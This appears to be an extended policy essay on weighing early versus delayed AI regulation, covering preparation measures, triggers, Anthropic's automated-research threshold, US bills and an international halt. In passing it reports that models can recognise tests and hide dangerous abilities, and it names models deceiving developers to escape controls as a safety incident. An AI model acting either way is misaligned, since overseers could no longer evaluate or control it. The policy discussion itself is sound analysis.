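This total is lower than the 26 for acting now. It is also lower than the total for waiting unprepared if late action without preparation would be less than about 73 percent effective.

Preparing is also worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger. If late action without preparation would be only 20 percent effective, paying 2 to raise that to 80 percent is worthwhile at any probability above about 3 percent, while adopting the full measure now requires a probability of 25 percent. But the example assumes that 2 is enough to buy the improvement and that the government learns of the danger in time to use it.

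### Radical optionality

The most developed proposal of this kind is "radical optionality", by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Under it, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on building the ability to regulate well later.

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. Transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. A technology this powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

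The need for oversight is easy to defend, since most supporters of free markets would still not let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. The assumption about lead times matters more to the calculation, because it implies that unprepared late action would be much less than 73 percent effective. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers take a long time, but Winter and Bullock don't estimate how much worse an unprepared government would perform.

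These are their main proposals for the United States, with the likely costs:

| Measure | Proposal | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers regularly send a federal agency their safety test results and security arrangements | Paperwork, which could grow |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report serious dangers to an agency even if nobody has broken a law | Some frivolous lawsuits and leaked trade secrets |
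| Evaluation | Congress gives the federal testing body a legal footing and more money | Public money |
| Security | The government writes detailed voluntary standards against the theft of models, and can require contractors to meet them | Compliance by contractors |
| Hiring | Agencies pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies | Public money |

Some of these measures impose very little burden. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would eventually add outside audits, which they admit are more burdensome.

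Whistleblower protection would fill a gap. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Yet a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

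Security also preserves options. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can delay the release, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen the model. Winter and Bullock also oppose a ban on state AI regulation before Congress has settled on a federal approach. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it might take years to replace the state rules or reverse the ban.

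### "A thousand times over"

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on such measures. They reason that even if a measure is 95 percent likely to waste the money spent on it, a 5 percent chance of "some positive impact" on the arrival of transformative AI would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

A programme with a 5 percent chance of success has an expected benefit of 1,000 times its cost only if success is worth 20,000 times the cost. A $100 million programme would have to bring benefits of $2 trillion if it succeeded. If success brought only $1 billion, the expected benefit would be $50 million, half of what the programme cost.

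Shulman and Thornley estimate that cutting catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so a 5 percent chance of achieving that cut is worth about $32 billion. This is a thousand times the cost of a $32 million programme, but only 32 times the cost of a $1 billion one. A 32-fold return is still excellent, so a more modest version of the claim could hold.

The assumption that failure only wastes money is harder to defend. If the $100 million programme also had a 5 percent chance of doing $2 trillion of harm, its expected benefit would disappear. Winter and Bullock partly allow for this by limiting their advice to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and by counting lost innovation as one of the harms. Policymakers would still have to judge which measures qualify. They would also have to choose among those that do, because political capital is limited and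 the tenth evaluator usually adds less than the first.

### Measures for any timeline

A *robust measure* is useful whether transformative AI comes soon, late or not at all. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments, whatever their views on timelines, invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. None of these depends on a particular AI design, so they should keep their value if the technology changes direction.

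Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as aggressive safety requirements if transformative AI is near, or a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers if it is not. The RAND researchers want policymakers to state their assumptions about timelines openly and revisit them as evidence arrives.

The test is harder to pass if transformative AI never comes. It does come in all of RAND's examples, whether in 2030, in 2050, or through a very different kind of AI. Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled. Government evaluators could still test existing models, but a large reserve of experts would be partly wasted. Many measures that people call robust would cost little in a false alarm but would also be of little use.

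Sarma and colleagues also match different policies to different kinds of evidence:

| Policy | When to act | What to build beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a dangerous capability | Access to models before release, and staff who can assess them |
| Economic adjustment | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Room in the budget for unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep between jobs |
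| Innovation | Continuously | Research programmes, trained people and computing infrastructure |

A demonstrated capability does not always justify a security measure by itself. The RAND researchers note that a capability's significance depends on practical obstacles to misuse and on whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

They also recognise that the plan for workers could fail. It assumes that disruption unfolds over years. If AI automated a wide range of office work quickly, new jobs might not appear in time for retraining to help. Their advice on innovation could also bring transformative AI closer, because it calls for steady public support for AI research.

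### Triggers

Preparation does not settle when the government should go further. A reader of a shorter version of Bullock's (2026) essay called this "the harder problem". One common answer is a *trigger*, an observable event chosen in advance that sets off a stronger measure or a review. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs.

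Sarma and colleagues give two possible triggers for reconsidering any policy that assumes long timelines. AI systems might complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or they might automate more than half of AI research.

Such a trigger is hard to word well. Winter and Bullock mention that engineers at some leading laboratories say AI already writes a significant majority of the code for new systems. AI might therefore already do more than half of research if planners measured it by lines of code, but the share could be much lower if they measured it by decisions about which experiments to run.

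The tests behind a trigger can also stop being informative. RAND describes a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects on which a leading model scored about 43 percent in 2020 and another scored 86 percent by 2023. Leading models' scores then became so similar that the test could barely distinguish between them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update outdated definitions, but they admit that this gives more power to officials who are less accountable than legislators.

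Sarma and colleagues at RAND warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They point out that AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. This is limited evidence against triggers, because nobody had committed to act when those milestones were reached. Their other reasons are stronger. People struggle to specify thresholds in advance and argue about their significance once a model crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

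Any trigger also has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose the government has paid 2 to prepare, and that it suffers the whole loss if the trigger doesn't go off in time. A sensitive trigger goes off in time for 90 percent of real dangers, but also goes off in half of the cases without danger. A strict trigger goes off in time for only half of real dangers, and goes off in 5 percent of the cases without danger.

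| Cost of the measure | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| 30 | 29.0 | 25.6 |

The totals are expected losses, again assuming a 30 percent chance of danger. The sensitive trigger is slightly better for the measure costing 20, and the strict one is clearly better for the measure costing 30. Governments can therefore accept more speculative triggers for cheap measures than for expensive ones.

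### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it if AI dramatically speeds up progress.

For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

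Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power each year, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9), because the yearly gains multiply.

The company had trouble applying the threshold long before reaching it. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out having reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required judgments "more subjective than we would like". In April it reworded the threshold because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity rather than overall progress. Doubling productivity would be far easier, since by Cotra's estimate researchers may have to work four to nine times as fast for overall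 progress to double.

By August the dispute was over very small differences. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two in its public risk report. METR calculated from the private version that the company's figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's later estimates fell on both sides of 2 depending on the method, so better arithmetic could not have settled the dispute.

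Anthropic's wording changed quickly that autumn in filings for its planned stock market listing. On October 26 it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

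Relying on expectations gives a company more time to act. As Zinner explains, test results show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waits for them makes its safety decisions late. But relying on expectations also means trusting a disputed forecast, a problem that triggers are supposed to avoid. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing.

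GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, explains that meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. The company doesn't have to slow down. The goals include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and testing its models' alignment systematically. The policy describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic also recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry, but won't commit to them unilaterally because less careful competitors might then take the lead.

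Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. An Anthropic employee makes this point in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, while acknowledging that people could easily have thought the earlier versions were binding. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds most of the evidence, decides when the threshold has been met and can change the response. A government that wanted a more dependable trigger would need its own access to the evidence and a response fixed in law, both arranged before the threshold was met.

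### Powers that invite their own use

Critics of government can object that building the capacity to regulate makes regulation more likely, whether or not the regulation is needed. Winter and Bullock describe this as giving the government a hammer, and they take the objection seriously. They reply that evaluators, reports and whistleblower protections don't give the government power to restrict anyone, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies.

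Unnecessary use would have to be very common to reverse the earlier result. If preparation led the government to adopt the measure costing 20 in half of all false alarms, the expected total would rise from 14 to 21, still below the 26 for acting now.

Deliberate abuse is more worrying because the harm can far exceed the cost of the measure. If preparing brought a 10 percent chance of an abuse with a harm of 100, the total would rise from 14 to 24. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be punishing Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They also note that a government might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency.

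Their remedy, White House oversight of agencies, cannot protect anyone from abuse by the White House itself. A reader of Bullock's article argued that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission and made it harder to build an expert staff there. Winter and Bullock suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but governments would first need a reliable way to test whether a system would refuse. The objection is therefore strongest against emergency powers and weakest against a testing laboratory, which would be of little use to an official who wanted to punish a company.

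### If change comes too fast

Supporters of stronger action object instead that these measures will be too weak or too late. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Bullock also concedes that people confident in the benefits of strict rules will think the strategy doesn't go far enough.

Suppose the government in the example suffers the whole loss if either its preparations or the warning comes too late. Preparing is then better than spending 20 now only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that both come in time. If capacity takes years to build, as assumed, the government has a reason to start early, but its preparations will fail if the danger arrives before the capacity is built.

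How serious this is depends largely on the forecast. Forethought's wide forecast leaves roughly a 10 percent chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, so preparations that take that long would probably be ready. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, perhaps less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks to stop it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace so that safety measures can catch up.

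Winter and Bullock's political reply, made in April 2026, was that a treaty or moratorium had no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future, so even people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. That is sensible if preparation doesn't compete with stronger measures. But legislators who have passed a reporting rule may feel that they have dealt with AI, which could delay a treaty or moratorium.

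Sarma and colleagues conclude that short timelines are a reason to start immediately and to favour measures that governments can carry out quickly. A government that shared Mowshowitz's forecast would start with reports from developers and emergency access to outside experts. It would gain little from a training programme whose first evaluators graduated in 2030. It would also have to consider the expensive measures now.

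## How advocates and governments have used the argument

Official reports usually name both errors without saying which is worse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The 2025 edition warned only that early action "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 wording is closer to Dean Ball's warning about rules that persist.

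Neither edition makes the asymmetric-payoff argument, which requires comparing how harmful the two errors in the dilemma would be. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, so anyone who cites them in favour of early action has to supply that comparison. They also find that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. This makes waiting less likely to produce clear evidence, but it also makes any law that relies on testing less effective.

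### California's report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* comes much closer to the argument. Governor Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in it that if the people who foresee the most extreme risks are right, the costs of inaction are "extremely high". In the same sentence, they say they are uncertain whether those people are right. They give no probability and do not compare the cost of inaction with the cost of a particular law.

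Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as their main evidence. Its designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another, and researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student released a program to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Policymakers responded to individual incidents rather than to the underlying weakness, and by the time the internet was a commercial network the flaws were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers now lose between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of GDP a year. They do not estimate how much of that loss better security in the 1980s would have prevented, so their example also lacks a measure of how effective early action would have been.

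Winter and Bullock use the same history to praise light regulation. The two readings are compatible, because one concerns the network's technical design and the other the rules for companies that did business on it. Ball and the California researchers (Bommasani and colleagues) also both assume that early choices are hard to reverse. Ball concludes that legislators should hold back, while the California researchers conclude that legislators should build safety in while they still can.

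The measures they favour are modest. Developers would publish information about their safety practices, outside researchers could test models without fear of lawsuits, employees could report dangers, and a government office would collect reports of harm. The argument can support low-cost measures like these even if they achieve little. For example, if the package cost 0.1 and prevented only 2 percent of a loss of 100, its action threshold would be 5 percent, well below the expert panel's forecasts.

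The report's history of tobacco shows, however, that a modest early measure can do harm if it takes the place of a better one. The first federal rule, in 1966, required cigarette packets to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of stronger warnings, and weak federal rules then overrode the states' efforts to go further.

### From SB 1047 to the transparency laws

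SB 1047 would have required more of developers. Besides writing a safety plan, developers of the largest models would have had to be able to shut them down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued those who did not comply. Four academics, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, defended the bill in an August 2024 letter as remarkably light-touch relative to the scale of the risks. That argument compares the bill's burden with the possible loss but leaves out how likely the loss is and how well the bill would prevent it. Opponents, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led the California report, feared that the bill would damage open models, start-ups and university research.

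In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in dangerous settings, even though smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He feared this would give the public a false sense of security. In the threshold formula, this is mostly a dispute about *e*, so supporters who responded by stressing how terrible a catastrophe would be did not address his objection.

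The bills that followed required less of developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties. Both laws penalise companies that fail to publish or report, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take adequate precautions.

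This is close to what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, and the argument supports it for the same reason. But publishing a plan doesn't prevent harm by itself. The laws are useful mainly for the evidence they produce, and their definitions limit that evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from 2026. In the state laws, a "critical safety incident" generally involves actual harm, such as a death, an injury or lost property, although a model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count. The federal draft doesn't require actual harm, but it leaves out this kind of deception. The state laws would therefore miss many near misses, and records of those would be especially useful to a government trying to learn before a disaster.

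### Why Amodei now asks for more

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported these laws and has since explained, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), why advocates asked for so little. He recalls that advocates could see how quickly AI was improving, while policymakers who looked only at existing products saw something like the latest consumer app. Advocates therefore concentrated on measures that kept options open, made it easier to react quickly or showed more clearly what was coming. His examples are transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data on AI's effects on jobs. He writes that these measures "have felt like all that was possible".

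Politics was only part of the reason Anthropic favored transparency over detailed rules. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or might act dangerously by itself, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. Transparency was meant to provide evidence for better rules later.

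Amodei thinks that time has come. Claude Mythos Preview was the turning point, because its ability to find software flaws showed that AI had become strategically important. He now wants the government to treat the most advanced models as it treats aircraft. Developers would have to submit these models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards.

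Amodei can legitimately argue for a costlier measure this way because he relies on new evidence, not on the low cost of the old requests. Knowing what a danger looks like can also make a rule more effective. Suppose a testing regime costs 10 and the loss is 100. If legislators write the rules without knowing what to test for and prevent a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 100 percent. If they know what to test for and prevent half, the threshold is 20 percent, even with the same forecast of the danger.

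The evidence is uneven, though. Mythos established the danger in cybersecurity, but Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind, so the case for acting on those still rests on a forecast. The comparison with aircraft also overstates how well AI testing would work. Aviation regulators know from decades of accidents how aircraft fail, and an aircraft does not behave differently during an inspection. Bengio and colleagues' finding that models can recognise tests suggests that a similar regime for AI would prevent less harm.

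Amodei also admits that the new policies are at least a year behind the technology. Advocates who ask for preparation first accept the risk of such delays, because preparatory measures keep a stronger response available but do not ensure that anyone adopts it in time.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's own lobbying fell short of Amodei's essay. Four months after the essay, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim judged it much weaker than a bill that members of both parties had already introduced, and thought it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Hashim worried more that passing a weak law would use up the chance to pass a strong one, as happened with the cigarette warning.

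### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models. None had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
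| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government sets safety standards, can block a release and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. They count as regulating rather than preparing, and the SAFE AI Act could go as far as a partial halt. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit the growth in capabilities and maintain a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

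Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, companies would make as much progress in that time as they previously would have in three years. The delay also weakens the case for the measures. Suppose a measure costs 10 and would prevent half of a loss of 100 if it started today. It would be worth taking if the chance of the loss were above 20 percent. If the loss is equally likely to occur at any point in the next three years, half of the danger comes before the measure starts, so the measure prevents only a quarter of the expected loss. The threshold then rises to 40 percent if the cost stays the same.

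Some delay is unavoidable because a regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can enforce them. This need for preparation does less to justify delaying reporting duties and whistleblower protections, which Congress could introduce sooner.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. This covers part of the gap, but it reverses the sequence that Winter and Bullock recommend, in which governments build expertise first and are very wary of emergency powers. If the new evaluators are among the delayed measures, the secretary would hold the bill's most drastic power for more than a year without their advice. Without good information, the secretary might issue a mistaken order, which could be expensive, or fail to issue a necessary one.

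Other members of Congress have proposed both weaker and stronger measures. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The employees asked the American government to prepare by supporting an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask it to slow the research yet. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, as *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported in September.

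### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made the most detailed case for a halt. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

Countries in the coalition would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1, a leading open model of early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Without that ban, better algorithms would undermine the limit on training,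 because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a permitted training run could produce what once required 81 times as much computing.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of the halt: useful AI that nobody would build, the loss of the American lead, burdens on industry and financial markets, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They still want the halt because many experts see a roughly 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI, and they consider that unacceptable. They argue that regulators in fields such as nuclear power impose strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

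That is an appeal to a maximum tolerable risk rather than a comparison of expected losses, but the comparison is possible. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, removing half of a 10 percent risk is worth $500,000 to each American. Spread over 20 years without discounting, that is about 29 percent of GDP a year. By that measure, the argument can justify even a very expensive halt, provided the halt removes half the risk. If secret projects or defections meant that it removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would be worth less than 3 percent of GDP a year.

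Counting lives gives a less favourable answer. Removing half of a 10 percent risk saves about 400 million people in expectation. If superintelligence were ready today and could prevent the 60 million deaths a year in the opposing wager, a halt of less than seven years would cancel out that gain. A 10 percent risk on its own therefore supports a halt of several years more easily than one of several decades. Slower cures, a later arrival of superintelligence, concern for future generations or a higher risk would each justify a longer halt. Scher and colleagues clearly think the risk is higher, since they doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence in time. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but want an agreement that can last longer in case the control problem proves hard.

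Some advocates of an early halt argue against waiting because nobody can predict at what scale a model will become dangerous. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which takes far more intrusive inspections. By then, chips will also have spread further, some perhaps to secret state facilities. These are good reasons to think a later halt would be less effective, though they don't show by how much.

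Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for their agreement, so they also describe a phased version that begins with transparency and confidence-building. The asymmetric-payoff argument easily supports this first stage. But governments that adopted the first stage because it required little of them would still need a separate case for each later stage, and the last stage would have to pass the full test for a halt.

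### The argument for speed

People who want AI to advance faster can use the same table with a different disaster in it:

| | AI decides which country leads | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Race ahead** | 1 | 1 (wasted investment) |
| **Hold back** | 100 (China leads) | 0 |

In this version, a false alarm means racing for an advantage that never appears, and acting late means permanent inferiority to a rival. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, relied on similar stakes. It predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it called for removing burdensome regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says the federal government was so concerned about discouraging AI development that it opposed state rules for advanced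 models.

The fear of falling behind is reasonable, and it is a serious objection to a halt by one country. If an authoritarian government gained a decisive lead, other countries might never recover. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States alone paused, Chinese companies could catch up in about six months.

The need to stay ahead is a poor objection to light rules. Dropping a rule as light as the Biden administration's reporting proposal adds almost nothing to the American lead, even if that lead is worth a great deal. The table also caps the loss from racing at 1. If racing raised the chance of a disaster with a loss of 100 by only 2 percentage points, it would add an expected loss of 2.

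Supporters of speed can also use a measure with little downside to justify one with a much larger one. Training more engineers and building power stations would strengthen American AI and still be useful if there turned out to be no race. That does not help to justify overriding every state's safety laws, which has different drawbacks. The Action Plan itself included preparation, as it called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks. Fear of China can also support some restrictions, including the limits on chip exports that Amodei counts among the measures that keep options open.

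The case for speed has since lost support in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Until then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to override state safety laws.

### Cheap reasons for costly measures

Advocates often argue against doing nothing and then use that argument to support whatever measure they favour. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, recalls that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and argues that it must not fail again. In that September article, Schiff's most specific request was for independent monitors inside AI companies to assess and report risks. By early December, Schiff was sponsoring the MONITOR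 Act, which would require companies to get permission before releasing a model. The failure on social media is a reason to do something about AI, but it can't show whether monitors are enough or whether licensing is worth its much greater burden.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act sometimes make it sound cheaper than it is. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" and that the bill brings in outsiders to check it. That accurately describes the audits, which are fairly cheap, but not the power to limit how fast capabilities grow, which could cost far more. Jacobs is more direct, mentioning civil penalties and emergency orders to stop dangerous models. Beyer comes closest to recognizing the risks of both acting too late and acting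 wrongly, since he insists that Congress act quickly and "get it right". None of the three says what the bill might cost if the alarm is false.

Bommasani and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking for measures about as modest as their evidence. Scher and colleagues ask for far more, but they avoid it too because they openly acknowledge that a halt would be very burdensome and argue that racing would be worse. Amodei now asks for binding tests and no longer relies on the argument that transparency imposes little burden. All three still omit an estimate of how much harm their measures would prevent, which critics of the more burdensome proposals are entitled to ask for.

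## What false alarms do to the credibility of those who warn

The threshold formula leaves out one effect of a false alarm. People who responded to it may trust later warnings less and ignore the next one. Even cheap preparation can lead to this *credibility loss*, because governments rarely prepare for a danger until someone has persuaded them that it is real.

In 2023, when prominent scientists and AI executives signed the statement about extinction, some people who shared their fears thought the campaign had succeeded too soon. They expected AI that could threaten humanity's survival to be more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen the ordinary benefits and harms of AI but no catastrophe. The scientists and politicians who had spoken up would look foolish and would struggle to be taken seriously just as the danger became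 acute. Those who foresaw this problem advised saying openly that the technology might be decades away and explaining why some choices could not wait. They also wanted better relations with researchers who study AI's present harms, since those researchers would probably look right in five years.

Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the transformation took decades, so nobody in 2033 would ridicule the warnings of 2023. Those who defended the worriers doubted this, because people who enjoyed useful and apparently harmless products might conclude that the danger had been imaginary. If harms did appear, anger about lost jobs or misinformation might do little to make powerful systems safer.

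Events since then have given each side some support. Political interest in the danger faded early in President Trump's second term, then recovered after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The recovery fits the reply that visible progress protects the credibility of people who warn. But the objection was about slow AI progress, and progress since 2023 has been fast, so its main prediction remains untested.

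### How many false alarms a disaster is worth

The boy in the fable lies about the wolf. People now accuse someone of crying wolf for any alarm that comes to nothing, however honest, and defenders of early warning think this standard is far too harsh. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. This is the 1 percent action threshold in another form, and it means that a good lookout will usually be wrong. (If the villagers save only half the flock when they come running, the limit falls to 49.)

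The villagers, however, have their own threshold. Suppose a wolf would do the shepherd a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, but would do the villagers who have to come running only ten times as much. The shepherd may still accept a twentieth false alarm, while the villagers' limit is nine. If they stop coming, nobody will answer the twenty-first call, even if there is a wolf.

With AI, too, responding to a warning can take far more work than issuing one. A researcher can publish a warning in an afternoon, but a legislature may spend months on a bill in response, and companies may spend years complying with it. Officials also have their own careers to consider. A researcher who issues a warning whenever the danger passes their own threshold could therefore make the audience less willing to respond.

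The calculation can include the credibility lost to false alarms. Suppose the measure that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 turns out to be a response to a false alarm, which makes people 20 percentage points less likely to heed a later warning. If there is a 30 percent chance of a later danger with the same loss, the expected loss from reduced credibility is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100, or 6. The threshold for acting on the first warning then rises from 1 percent to about 6.6 percent. If the false alarm makes people only 2 points less likely to respond, the threshold rises to 1.6 percent. The case for frequent warnings therefore depends heavily on how much each false alarm reduces trust.

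### How an accurate warner loses trust

Some loss of trust after false alarms is reasonable. If someone correctly warns that each of twenty unrelated dangers has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, there is about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) that no disaster happens. In that case, a listener cannot easily distinguish this person from someone whose warnings mean nothing, because the dangers in empty warnings never materialise either.

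Suppose the listener starts at even odds between the two. After twenty quiet warnings, the probability that the warner is the accurate one is

0.36 / (0.36 + 1) = 26 percent

The table shows the listener's trust over time. The last column is that trust multiplied by 5 percent, which gives the chance of disaster the listener should assign to the next warning.

| Warnings without incident | Chance of this if the warner is accurate | Listener's trust | Chance of disaster next time |
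|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 2.50% |
| 8 | 66% | 40% | 1.99% |
| 20 | 36% | 26% | 1.32% |
| 28 | 24% | 19% | 0.96% |

A listener with a threshold of 1 percent should keep responding until 28 warnings have passed quietly, while one with a threshold of 2 percent should stop after eight. Even an accurate warner has a 66 percent chance that the first eight warnings will all pass quietly, so the second listener will usually give up on an accurate warner. Neither the listener nor the warner has made a mistake, because the evidence arrives too slowly to tell a good warner from a useless one.

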